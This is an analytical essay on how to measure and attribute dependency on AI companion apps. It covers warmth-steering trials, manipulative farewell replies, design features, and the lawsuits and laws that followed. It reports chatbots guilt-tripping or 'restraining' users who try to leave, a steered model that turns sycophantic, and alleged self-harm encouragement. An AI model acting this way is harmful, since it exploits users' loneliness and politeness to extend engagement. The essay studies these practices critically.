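A behavioral measure gave a different result. In the first experiment in *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?* (Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues, 2026), 95 young adults repeatedly chose whether to exert effort for time on TikTok or Netflix. They were about equally willing to work for either but liked TikTok less, so the gap between wanting and liking was wider for TikTok. In the second experiment, with 235 people, those who felt addicted to TikTok liked it more than the others did and showed no clear sign of wanting it more.

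Gunschera and colleagues see this as evidence against treating problematic social media use as an addiction like those to drugs. But their measure of wanting may not be specific enough to settle the question. When they made TikTok gray and silent, people liked it far less, but their wanting scores didn't fall. The scores may therefore reflect a general readiness to do tasks for rewards more than a desire to use TikTok.

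A gap between wanting and liking is therefore not an established sign of behavioral addiction. It can still help an evaluator compare two versions of a product, provided they report both scores, because a dull app can produce the same gap as a compelling one.

### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

The most direct evidence on AI companions comes from two trials in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, December 2025). The trials studied relationship-seeking AI, meaning a model that shows human-like emotion and acts to build a personal bond with the user. The researchers wanted to vary this behavior in small steps, as a pharmacologist varies a dose.

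The researchers started with Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internals outsiders can modify. From thousands of paired examples, they trained a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity toward relationship-seeking replies when added and away from them when subtracted. A multiplier, λ, sets the strength. At λ = 1, the model is at its warmest: it jokes, expresses feelings and talks as if it had a life of its own. At λ = −1 it is cold and formal, and at 0 it behaves as usual. The trials also used −0.5 and 0.5. The researchers preferred this method to written instructions because users can often persuade a chatbot to ignore its instructions. In simulations, requests such as "act more like a tool" barely changed the steered model's behavior.

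In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers recruited them to match the census on age, gender and race. Of these adults, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the end. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five settings, to either personal and emotional topics or UK policy debates, and to a model with or without memory of earlier chats. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

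The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones in the four-week trial. The first five measures run from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Measure | Warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.40 | The advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (not significant) | The difference stayed about the same |
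| Feeling that it understood the user | +10.34 | Fell in all groups, and faster with warmer settings |
| Separation distress: sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 | Rose in all groups, and faster with warmer settings |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 | Compared at the end, adjusting for the start |
| Emotional health | 0.00 (not significant) | Compared at the end, adjusting for the start |
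| Social health, including loneliness | +0.04 (not significant) | Compared at the end, adjusting for the start |

People also felt slightly better right after talking to a warm model than after a cold one, but this boost shrank over the month. The warm models moved people's view of the AI about 14 points toward "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, although the average user still saw it as more of a tool. A single session with a warm model had no significant effect on people's intention to seek AI companionship a month later.

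More than half of the fall from 11 points to 4 came from people getting used to cold chatbots rather than tiring of warm ones. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, or about three points out of 100 between the first and twentieth sessions, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19 per session, or nearly four points. A company that tested for one day would have greatly overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth, which matters because developers often train models on ratings of single conversations.

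People who discussed personal and emotional topics relied on the AI more than those who debated policy. Their intention to seek AI companionship was 7.5 points higher, and their emotional health at the end was 0.06 standard deviations lower. They did about as well as people who had only one session, whereas the policy group did better. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that people in the emotional chats missed out on a benefit but were not directly harmed. The model's memory of earlier chats made little difference to most results.

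### Four profiles and the number needed to harm

Averages can hide people whose wanting and liking diverge, so Kirk and colleagues estimated each participant's trends over the month. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable the person found the AI, and wanting by separation distress.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% (aligned engagement) | 13.8% (healthy satiation) |
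| **Liking fell** | 23.0% (signs of dependency) | 18.1% (aligned disengagement) |

Wanting the AI rose in 68.2% of participants, and liking it fell in 41.1%. If the two changes were unrelated, about 28% of people (0.682 × 0.411) would show both by chance. The actual share was lower, at 23.0%, because wanting and liking tended to move together. So the 23.0% alone is not evidence that AI causes wanting and liking to diverge.

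The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. Kirk and colleagues express it as a number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

Number needed to harm = 1 / (risk among the exposed − risk among the unexposed)

Their odds ratio for the dependency profile was 1.28, meaning that its odds were 1.28 times as high with the warm models as with the cold ones. The published figures imply a risk of about 21% with the cold models, so the calculation runs as follows:

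- The odds with the cold models are 0.21 / 0.79 = 0.266.
- The odds with the warm models are 0.266 × 1.28 = 0.340.
- This corresponds to a risk of 0.340 / 1.340 = 0.254, or 25.4%.
- The difference is 4.4 percentage points, and 1 / 0.044 is about 23.

For every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more showed the dependency profile. The p-value was 0.025, but the test was only for an increase, and a test for a difference in either direction would have been borderline. The true figure could plausibly be one more person in every 12, or one in so many that the effect hardly matters.

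Emotional topics also had a number needed to harm of 23 when compared with policy debates. The most relevant comparison for companions is between people who discussed emotional topics with a warm model and people who discussed policy with a cold one. The odds ratio was 1.70 and the number needed to harm was 11, which implies that about 27% of the first group had the dependency profile, compared with about 18% of the second. The evidence for this difference is much stronger (p = 0.002), but the groups differed in both warmth and topic, so the comparison can't show what warmth adds to an emotional conversation.

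### Whether this amounts to dependency

Excitement fades in good friendships too, while attachment deepens. After twenty years, a woman may find her husband's stories less exciting and still miss him more when he travels. Kirk and colleagues accept the comparison but reply that a maturing relationship brings benefits, whereas their participants felt less understood as the weeks passed and were no healthier at the end of the month.

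The point about feeling understood is good, but the point about health is weaker. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes add up to three hours and twenty minutes at most, and few people would become measurably less lonely after so little time with a new human friend. The warm models didn't measurably worsen people's health on average either.

Separation distress is also an odd measure of wanting. In Robinson and Berridge's theory, wanting is a pull toward something, while sadness at parting is closer to grief. The weekly survey did ask whether people wished they could talk to the AI between sessions, which is closer to wanting. But Kirk and colleagues combined the answers with a question about using the AI's information or advice, and the warm models raised that combined score by only 2.71 points. The rise in sadness also came mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily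 access, and people can be sad that something is ending without having wanted it more each week.

Because people may misreport their feelings, the researchers also tested their behavior. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave or stay to say goodbye to the AI. Of those in the four-week trial, 44% said goodbye, and these people had reported far more separation distress than the others (65.6 against 35.9). These distress scores therefore seem to measure something real. But the warm models did not produce significantly more goodbyes overall than the cold ones, partly because many users of the coldest model also said goodbye.

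The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session. Growing attachment could explain this, but Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to the two trials, and those willing to chat every weekday for a month may have been keener on AI from the start. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison can't establish causation. The same caution applies to their suggestion that emotional chats were a missed opportunity, but not to the comparisons between warm and cold models within the four-week trial.

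Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 and was lower at the warmest setting, whereas a higher dose of a drug usually means more dependence. Kirk and colleagues compare this drop to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. The result counts against a simple analogy with drugs. But engagement also peaked at 0.5, so a developer who tuned a model for engagement could unintentionally arrive at the setting that creates the most attachment.

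Developers may already be close to λ = 0.5. Kirk and colleagues had another AI model score 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking behavior, on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year, and the median model from 2025 scored about the same as the steered model at λ = 0.28. Each unit of λ adds roughly 2.4 points, so at that pace the median model would have reached the equivalent of λ = 0.5 during 2026. This is an extrapolation, and companies can change course.

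Warmth may not be the only cause of these effects. The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its scores on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, though the trials used a narrower range of λ. Some participants may have grown attached to the model because it agreed with them, and a friendly model that sometimes disagreed might have had less effect.

The most serious gap is that the dependency profile doesn't require loss of control or functional impairment. The main analysis used only the direction of each trend, so someone could enter the profile by rating the chats slightly lower and feeling a little sadder on the last Friday. Kirk and colleagues suggest that heavy use may displace healthier activities and warn that vulnerable users could fare worse than the general population, but they don't say that the people in this profile were addicted. The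 trial supports a narrower conclusion that is still important for judging a product: a warmer chatbot made people more attached and more interested in AI companionship without being more helpful or improving their health.

### Running the test on a companion app

A company could run a more informative test on its own app, because it can see what people do when nobody pays them to chat. It would randomly assign consenting new users to at least three levels of warmth, including the current one, because two levels could miss a peak between them. The test should last three months or more and have no announced end date, so that sadness about the ending isn't mistaken for growing desire.

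To measure liking, the app can ask people after a random sample of chats how much they enjoyed them. To measure wanting, it should ask at other times of day how strongly they want to chat right now, and whether they wish they didn't. It needs the second question because wanting to chat is often healthy. In *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?*, Allache, Auriacombe and colleagues (2026) distinguish craving in addiction from ordinary desire partly by whether it is unwanted and persists even when the person hasn't gone without. If Omar wants to talk after a weekend alone, that is like wanting lunch after skipping breakfast. If he still feels the pull an hour after a long chat and wishes he didn't, the company should take it more seriously. Allache and colleagues also cite studies in which stronger craving made gambling or pornography use more likely over the next few hours, and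 the company can check its logs to see whether the same is true of chatting.

Since people can misjudge how much they want something, the company should add a task like the one Gunschera and colleagues used. It could offer users ten extra minutes with the companion for a tedious job, such as tapping the screen several hundred times, and ten minutes of a favorite show for the same job. Before relying on the results, it should check that people do less work for a deliberately dull version of the chatbot. If they don't, the task isn't measuring how much they want the companion.

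The company should decide in advance how large a change counts as a rise or fall, so that it doesn't count trivial drift as either. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 21% to 25.4%, it would need about 1,450 users in each group, compared with about 800 on each side of Kirk and colleagues' main comparison. An app with a million users could easily recruit enough.

| Wanting | Enjoyment | What the evaluator should check next |
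|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Whether users can still stop when they mean to. If so, this is probably enthusiasm, like Ana's for her saga. |
| Rises | Stays level or falls | Whether users have tried to cut down, and whether sleep, work or friendships have suffered |
| Stays level or falls | Falls, but use does not | Whether something other than desire, such as guilt, keeps users there |
| Falls | Stays level or rises | Whether users are simply content with less |

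Maria would probably fall in the third row, because the hurt goodbyes keep her in the chat and she doesn't long for her companion during the day. Her app would pass a test that measured only rising desire, so the company should also ask users how much they enjoyed the last few minutes of a chat and why they stayed.

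## Tracing harm to the product's design

If an evaluator's tests show that users of Maria's app often stay longer than they mean to and regret it the next day, the developer can still answer that its users are lonely and would overstay in any app. To check this, the evaluator has to remove a specific feature, such as the character acting hurt when users say goodbye, and see whether they still overstay. Gambling researchers had this argument about slot machines before anyone had it about games or social media.

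### From the gambler to the machine

Most people who gamble never get into serious trouble, so researchers asked what was different about those who do. After years of research in Las Vegas, the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll argued in *Addiction by Design* (2012) that this question leaves out the manufacturers, who design slot machines to keep people playing.

Slot machines pay out on a variable ratio schedule, meaning a reward comes after an unpredictable number of plays. Any play could win, so there is no obvious moment to stop. The machines also produce near misses, such as two cherries with a third just above the line. In an experiment Luke Clark and colleagues published in 2009, people found near misses less pleasant than clear losses but wanted to play more after them, at least when they had chosen the symbol they were betting on.

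Video games use similar schedules. *A taxonomy of technology design features that promote potentially addictive online behaviours* (Flayelle, Brevers and colleagues, 2023) describes games that combine two of them. A player might earn a few coins for every enemy killed and occasionally find a rare sword, so one reward is always close and another could come at any moment. Many games also sell loot boxes, whose contents are random. People who spend more on them tend to have more symptoms of problem gaming and problem gambling. The review *The Ethical Issues of Social Media Companies and the Attention Economy* reports that many critics see a "slot machine effect" in social media's endless feeds and autoplay, because the next post might be one the user likes.

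A companion's replies also vary in quality, and many apps let users regenerate a reply they dislike. Regenerating could work like pulling a slot machine's lever, with an almost perfect reply as the near miss. Chai's experiment is evidence against this, because more users came back when the app chose replies they were unlikely to regenerate.

If a product's design is partly to blame for harm, telling users to control themselves seems unfair. *Towards a Theory of Digital Well-Being* compares social media users with smokers, who hardly deserve blame for a habit that tobacco makes so hard to control. But the comparison applies only if social media is addictive, which is disputed.

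### What research on features has found

Flayelle, Brevers and colleagues reviewed evidence on gaming, gambling, online sex, shopping, social networking and television streaming to see which design features might weaken people's control, and grouped the features by possible mechanism. The table gives four of these mechanisms, with examples based on the review and on a conference summary of the same taxonomy, *Toward a classification of technology design features promoting potentially addictive online behaviors*. The last column suggests similar things a companion app might do.

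| How the feature might weaken control | Example | Possible counterpart in a companion |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable rewards build a habit | A rare item after an unknown number of kills | An unusually tender reply now and then |
| Time pressure discourages reflection | A promotion that ends tonight | A character who is "only awake" for another hour |
| Partial progress makes it harder to stop | A progress bar | A relationship level that rises with daily chats |
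| The activity seems to continue without the user | A game world that keeps running after players log off | A character who describes waiting all day |

An evaluator can use a taxonomy like this to decide what to test, but there is little evidence that any of these features causes loss of control. Most studies survey people only once, so they can't show whether people used the feature before they had the problem. Players of massively multiplayer online games, for example, report more gaming problems than other players, but they also report more depression and social anxiety. These games may cause problems or attract people who already have them.

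*Understanding the interplay between video game design features and dysregulated gaming patterns*, a 2025 follow-up by Flayelle, Andronicos and colleagues, describes the evidence as still sparse. Many studies use small groups of volunteers, which may not include anyone with impaired control. Researchers have nevertheless built at least two tools that rate a game's addictive potential from its features, and these ratings can't be more reliable than the evidence on each feature.

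Flayelle and Andronicos also reject the idea that some features are "addictive" and affect everyone alike. They want researchers to study which features weaken users' control, and why, when and for whom. A limited-time offer may work better late in the day, when people are tired. By the same reasoning, a companion that acts hurt when a user says goodbye might keep a lonely person talking at midnight but merely amuse someone else at lunch. To study such differences in games, they recommend experiments in which people play versions that differ in a chosen feature, along with companies' records of play.

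The digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2026) argues that addictive design comes from several features together, including some that people value, such as a sense of community. Removing one feature might therefore change little, even if the combination does harm. By contrast, a website can have a single manipulative feature, such as a subscription that is hard to cancel, and be fine otherwise.

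### What companions say when users leave

The best evidence on a single feature of companions concerns goodbyes. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, the share that included a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and it could exceed half among the longest conversations. An app can therefore often detect when a user is about to leave.

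The researchers then tested six popular apps. For each app, a script using GPT-4o held 200 conversations with a companion, exchanging four pairs of messages and then saying goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies to these farewells. In the latest version of the paper, 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps used at least one of six manipulative tactics. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The 37.4% excludes the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and used none of the tactics. Including it would lower the figure to 31.2%.

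To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave each person a randomly chosen reply, either neutral or using one of five tactics, and the person could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange with one of these replies and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The researchers registered their plans for both experiments in advance.

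| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent after goodbye | Seconds spent after goodbye | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral reply | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
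| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on talking | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares total more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. For the intention to quit, the neutral reply was a plainer "Okay. That's all for now."

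All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply. The widely quoted figure of up to 14 times more engagement comes from the fear-of-missing-out tactic, which raised the average from 0.23 messages to 3.60. The ratio is large because people who got a neutral reply sent almost nothing. The tactic added about three messages and 82 seconds, while the most common tactic in the apps added 27 seconds. The extra time could add up for someone who says goodbye every night, but the experiment didn't test repeated use.

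The researchers also told participants their time was up and gave them three goodbyes to choose from, so participants hadn't decided to leave on their own. All of the tactics invite an answer, while "Goodbye and take care" doesn't. A friendly question such as "Same time tomorrow?" might also have drawn another message, so some of the effect may come from ordinary conversation. A better test would include a warm reply that asks a harmless question.

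### Curiosity, anger and the cost to the company

De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt just after the companion's reply, and neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why they kept chatting. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages but not why they stayed longer, which fits a short burst of protest, such as one person's message, "You can't stop me". Curiosity explained the effect of replies that appealed to the fear of missing out.

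These explanations rest partly on what people later remembered feeling, but a further experiment with 1,160 people supports the role of curiosity. The researchers randomly assigned them either a neutral reply or a promise of one more thing to say, after 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. The promise raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and left enjoyment unchanged. It worked equally well after 5 minutes, so it doesn't depend on a close bond.

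Politeness mattered too. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a companion's manipulative farewell message. In 75% of them the person said again that they were leaving, and 43% of people replied politely. Some reassured the companion or offered to come back later. Maria may have stayed the extra ten minutes mostly to be polite.

Guilt might affect her more than it affected the participants in the experiment, since she has known her character for months. De Freitas and colleagues expected guilt to have little effect in a single conversation with a stranger, and they did not test people in long relationships with a companion.

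The ratings suggest that customers would punish some of these tactics by leaving. People who read the needy or coercive replies were much more likely to say they would quit and warn others, and more inclined to think the company deserved a lawsuit. But the promise of one more thing to say, which kept people longest, did not significantly raise any of these ratings. A company could therefore drop every tactic its users complained about and still keep the most effective one. These were reactions to an invented app, however, and few people may act on them.

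De Freitas and colleagues don't establish why the apps produce these replies. A developer may have written them into the instructions, training may have rewarded them, or the model may have copied them from fiction. On apps such as Character.AI, where users create the characters, a user may have deliberately written a possessive boyfriend. An evaluator who wants to attribute the replies to a design decision has to establish the cause.

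### When a goodbye is manipulative or exploitative

De Freitas and colleagues classified replies by their wording, which on its own is a poor guide to whether a company has wronged anyone. They count "You're leaving already?" as manipulative, although friends say the same thing when someone leaves a party. Even without such replies, at least 246 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps used another manipulative tactic, so the practice is still common.

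In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation more precisely, as covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. Persuasion, by contrast, openly gives people reasons, and coercion openly leaves them no acceptable choice. A character who begs the user to stay is pressuring her openly, so the begging itself may not count as manipulation. A character's promise that it has one more thing to say fits the definition better, because the user may not realize that it has nothing in particular to say.

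Exploitation doesn't require secrecy. Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez argued in 2021 that social media companies exploit users by addicting them and then taking unfair advantage of the addiction to profit from their attention. Their argument fits Daniel better than Maria, who isn't addicted, but a company can also take unfair advantage of someone's kindness. If Maria's developer earns money from each extra minute and knows she stays only to spare the character's feelings, it is profiting from a weakness to her detriment.

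Suppose Maria says goodnight and her companion answers, "I loved talking tonight. I'll miss you. Sleep well." The reply is warm, sounds sincere and lets her go. If the developer only wanted a pleasant ending, and users who think about it are glad of it, the reply meets neither definition. But suppose the developer tested fifty goodbyes on lonely users and kept this one because it brought them back soonest. Maria takes it as affection and doesn't know why the company chose it, and it works because she is lonely. The same words now meet Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition. Whether the reply is also exploitative depends on whether she would be glad to have come back.

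The evaluator therefore can't settle the question from the transcript and needs the company's records. It would also help if the company told a random half of users why it chose the line and checked whether they still came back as often. If the effect disappears in that group, it depended on users not knowing the reason.

The line "I'll miss you" raises a separate problem of honesty. If Maria believes that the character suffers when she leaves, she is acting on something the company probably has no good evidence for. Many users will take the line as fiction, so the evaluator should ask users whether they do.

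Intent is harder to establish. If training produced the companion's hurt goodbyes by accident, nobody at the company may have meant to manipulate Maria. But once an employee notices that these goodbyes lengthen sessions and the company keeps them for that reason, keeping them is a deliberate choice. *Attentional Harms and Digital Inequalities* accepts that the line between persuasive and manipulative design is sometimes vague. Some companies will also have suspected such an effect and never checked.

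### Four kinds of proof

An evaluator can test whether a feature causes harm by removing it or varying its strength. Evidence about what the company knew and whether it had a better option helps show whether the company is at fault.

| Evidence | What it would look like for the hurt goodbyes | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the feature changes the outcome | Users who get plain goodbyes overstay less and fail less often when they try to cut down | Another feature may take over, or users may move to another app |
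| More of the feature does more | Overstaying rises as the share of hurt goodbyes goes from none to a quarter, a half and all | The effect may peak in the middle |
| The company knew | A test report shows longer sessions and more regret, and the company released the feature anyway | Employees may have been wrong about what it did |
| A less harmful design was available | Plain goodbyes cost little and users like them as much | The alternative may bring harms of its own |

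Comparing only two strengths of a feature can mislead. In Kirk and colleagues' trials, attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, so comparing only that level with the warmest would have made warmth appear to reduce attachment.

Statements from insiders need similar care. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* quotes a former president of Facebook who described the site's design as "exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology". The remark is good evidence of what the designers were trying to do, but not of whether they succeeded.

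Even a clean experiment may not tell us whether a feature harmed a particular person. Suppose that, at random, half of an app's users get hurt goodbyes for six months and half get plain ones. In the first group, 3% repeatedly fail to cut down, and in the second, 2% do. If *R*₁ is the rate with the feature and *R*₀ the rate without it, and the feature protects nobody, then the share of cases in the first group that would not have occurred without it is:

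(*R*₁ − *R*₀) / *R*₁ = (3 − 2) / 3 = about 33%

In an app with a million users, the hurt goodbyes would cause 10,000 extra cases. But for any one affected user, if we know nothing else about him, there is only a one in three chance that plain goodbyes would have spared him. Someone who sues for damages generally has to show that the company's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. In cases about toxic substances, some US courts have looked for a doubling of the risk, because the exposure then accounts for half of the cases among exposed people. A regulator who wants to prevent the 10,000 extra cases doesn't need to know which users' cases the hurt goodbyes caused.

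Evidence about an individual user can change how likely it is that the product's design caused the harm. If Daniel's logs show that he said goodnight forty times in a month and went back to chatting each time the character protested, those protests become a much more likely cause of his harm.

### What courts have asked about social media

In 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. The jurors decided that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their wellbeing, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies appealed in July.

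Under California law, a plaintiff in such a case has to show that the company's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, though not necessarily the only one. The jury could therefore hold the companies liable even if the woman also had other troubles. But nobody can observe how she would have grown up without Instagram, so a jury has to infer what removing the platform or a feature would have changed. Because the verdict concerns one person, it is weak evidence about how many others a feature harms.

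Meta settled the states' case on August 26, before a verdict, about a week into a federal trial in Oakland involving four of the states. Ortutay, Chan and Huamani report in *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES* that Meta agreed to pay 48 states up to $18 billion over ten years, subject to court approval. The full sum is due only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims*. New Mexico is not part of the deal because it had already won its own trial against Meta, and Florida's attorney general thought the terms too weak. Lawsuits from individuals and school districts continue.

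In a settlement, Meta agreed to disable features such as "like" counts and, as ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) describes, to set a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18. The settlement helps establish that other designs are possible, but it doesn't establish that the features caused harm, since a company may settle to avoid the risk of losing.

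The limit could also provide some of the missing evidence on causation. Users who are nearly 18 will have it and those who have just turned 18 won't, but the two groups should otherwise be much alike. If the older group sleeps less or regrets more of its use, the limit probably caused the difference. Researchers would have to account for users who lie about their age and those whose limit has been lifted.

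### The cases against Character.AI and OpenAI

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026 and released the full complaint in October. The state calls the products defective and says their design "prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing", according to Horwitz's *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (2026). The complaint describes a chatbot that advised a user to starve for a week or two and another that encouraged someone to cut themselves. It is unclear how these chats came about. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) found no ruling on the allegations in early December.

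If the chats are genuine, they are appalling, but they don't by themselves show that engagement optimization was the cause. In an email the state cites, a user reported that a chatbot had told them to throw themselves off a bridge. That seems unlikely to keep someone in the app. A missing safety filter or a cruel character written by another user could explain it better. Kentucky may not need to separate these causes to prove the product defective, but an evaluator does, because the remedies differ. A filter might stop the advice about starving but not the hurt goodbyes.

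The cases against OpenAI connect engagement to harm more directly. On October 14, eight states sued the company in their own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September.

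The eight states are suing OpenAI under consumer protection law, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), and accuse the company of deceiving adults as well as hurting children. A deception claim depends largely on what the company told people and what it knew, so the states can argue it without proving that anyone was addicted or that a particular feature caused a particular injury. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

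The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025 may be the most useful evidence for the claim that agreeableness did the damage. OpenAI tested the update on a random group of users before releasing it, and it knows who used it in the days before the withdrawal. If conversations that fed delusions became more common among users who got the update and less common once it was gone, that would be close to a removal test. The test would cover only a few days, so it could miss harm that builds up slowly. OpenAI knew that the update was flattering people at least by the time it withdrew it, because it said so publicly.

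### The companies' answers

OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading" protections for young people, including parental controls and break reminders. It also says that no system can be perfect and that states should make rules for the whole industry instead of one company. The protections help OpenAI's case if they work, but they also show that safer designs are feasible and raise the question of why OpenAI introduced them when it did. Doing better than competitors doesn't show that a design is safe, since all of the designs may be bad. Common rules would be fairer, but their absence has no bearing on whether ChatGPT harmed someone.

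In January, Character.AI and Google settled a lawsuit by the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself after a Character.AI chatbot allegedly encouraged him to. Google licensed Character.AI's technology in 2024 and rehired its founders, but says it had no role in developing the company's products. If Google's account is right, evidence about the design counts only against Character.AI.

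A product's design can harm some users even if most have no trouble with it, just as peanuts cause a reaction in someone who is allergic but are harmless to most people. Any of these companies could also borrow an argument from Flayelle and Andronicos to claim that, because most people use the product without trouble, the cause must lie in the few who don't. But Flayelle and Andronicos themselves want research on design features to guide policy and more ethical products. What a company should do does depend on the fact that only some users are vulnerable. If it can't identify them, it may have to change the feature for everyone or let people opt in. If it can, as the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to, it has less excuse for exposing them.

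Social media companies can point out that other people write the posts. That defense is weaker for a chatbot's developer, because its own model writes the replies, though users may have written the character. Because the model is its own, the developer can also change the product's behavior overnight. Character.AI restricted minors' access to some features before filing for bankruptcy. In October, 40 attorneys general warned that these limits are voluntary and incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL SEEKS CONSUMER PROTECTIONS IN CHARACTER.AI BANKRUPTCY* (2026). An evaluator should therefore record which version of a companion the evidence concerns, and repeat the main tests when the model, its instructions or its owner changes.

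## How laws and company standards draw the line

Suppose an experiment shows that users of Maria's app stay too long because the chatbot acts hurt when they say goodbye. The companion laws of California, New York and Connecticut would still allow the developer to keep this feature. Maria is an adult, and these laws protect adults mainly from being encouraged to commit suicide and from mistaking a chatbot for a person. If she were 16, whether the feature was legal would depend on her state. Lawmakers have based their rules on session length, age, design features, harm and the company's intent, and each test misses different users.

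### Laws that go by the clock

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, has applied since January 2026. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the app must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. For users of any age, operators must have a protocol to stop chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

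New York's companion law took effect two months earlier and covers adults too. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) similarly requires detecting suicidal users and referring them to help. The Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires telling users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. State Assembly member Alex Bores says in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that the reminder is meant to interrupt growing emotional attachment.

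Reminders every three hours reach the wrong people. Ana, who writes her saga for four hours and regrets none of it, would get one. Maria and Grace would never get one mid-chat because their sessions are too short. Victor means to stop at midnight, but a reminder would arrive then only if he started at nine. California's law also does not specify how long a pause must be to restart the three-hour count.

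The March 2025 version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals" or encouraging more use, and to undergo regular outside audits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *Companion chatbots* (2025). The final law includes none of these requirements. Several advocacy groups withdrew their support after the industry obtained changes to the bill, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission.

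The lost clause also had weaknesses. Its idea about unpredictable rewards came from gambling and may not fit chatbots, as Chai's experiment suggests. Its wording about encouraging use was broad enough to cover a companion that wished Omar luck with an interview and invited him to report back afterward. But the clause at least addressed what the company had built, and it protected adults.

California returned to the subject in September 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that SB 1119 limits the time minors can spend using chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if one detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the bill. California will also require developers to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot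 behavior with kids* (2026). If the auditors can see test results and training targets, the audit could prove more useful than the time limits, because hours alone can't distinguish a teenager like Ana from one like Daniel.

### Laws that list forbidden features

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), known as SB 5, addresses Maria's problem almost exactly, but only for minors. From January 2027, an operator that knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18 must take measures to prevent eight kinds of manipulation "intended to extend interaction". One is "simulating feelings of emotional distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment" when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account. Others include excessive praise, building a romantic bond and isolating the user from family or friends.

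The list covers most of the farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. It less clearly covers the message that kept people longest, a promise of one more thing to say, which involves no distress or guilt. Connecticut could still act if it showed that the company had designed the message to discourage users from taking a break.

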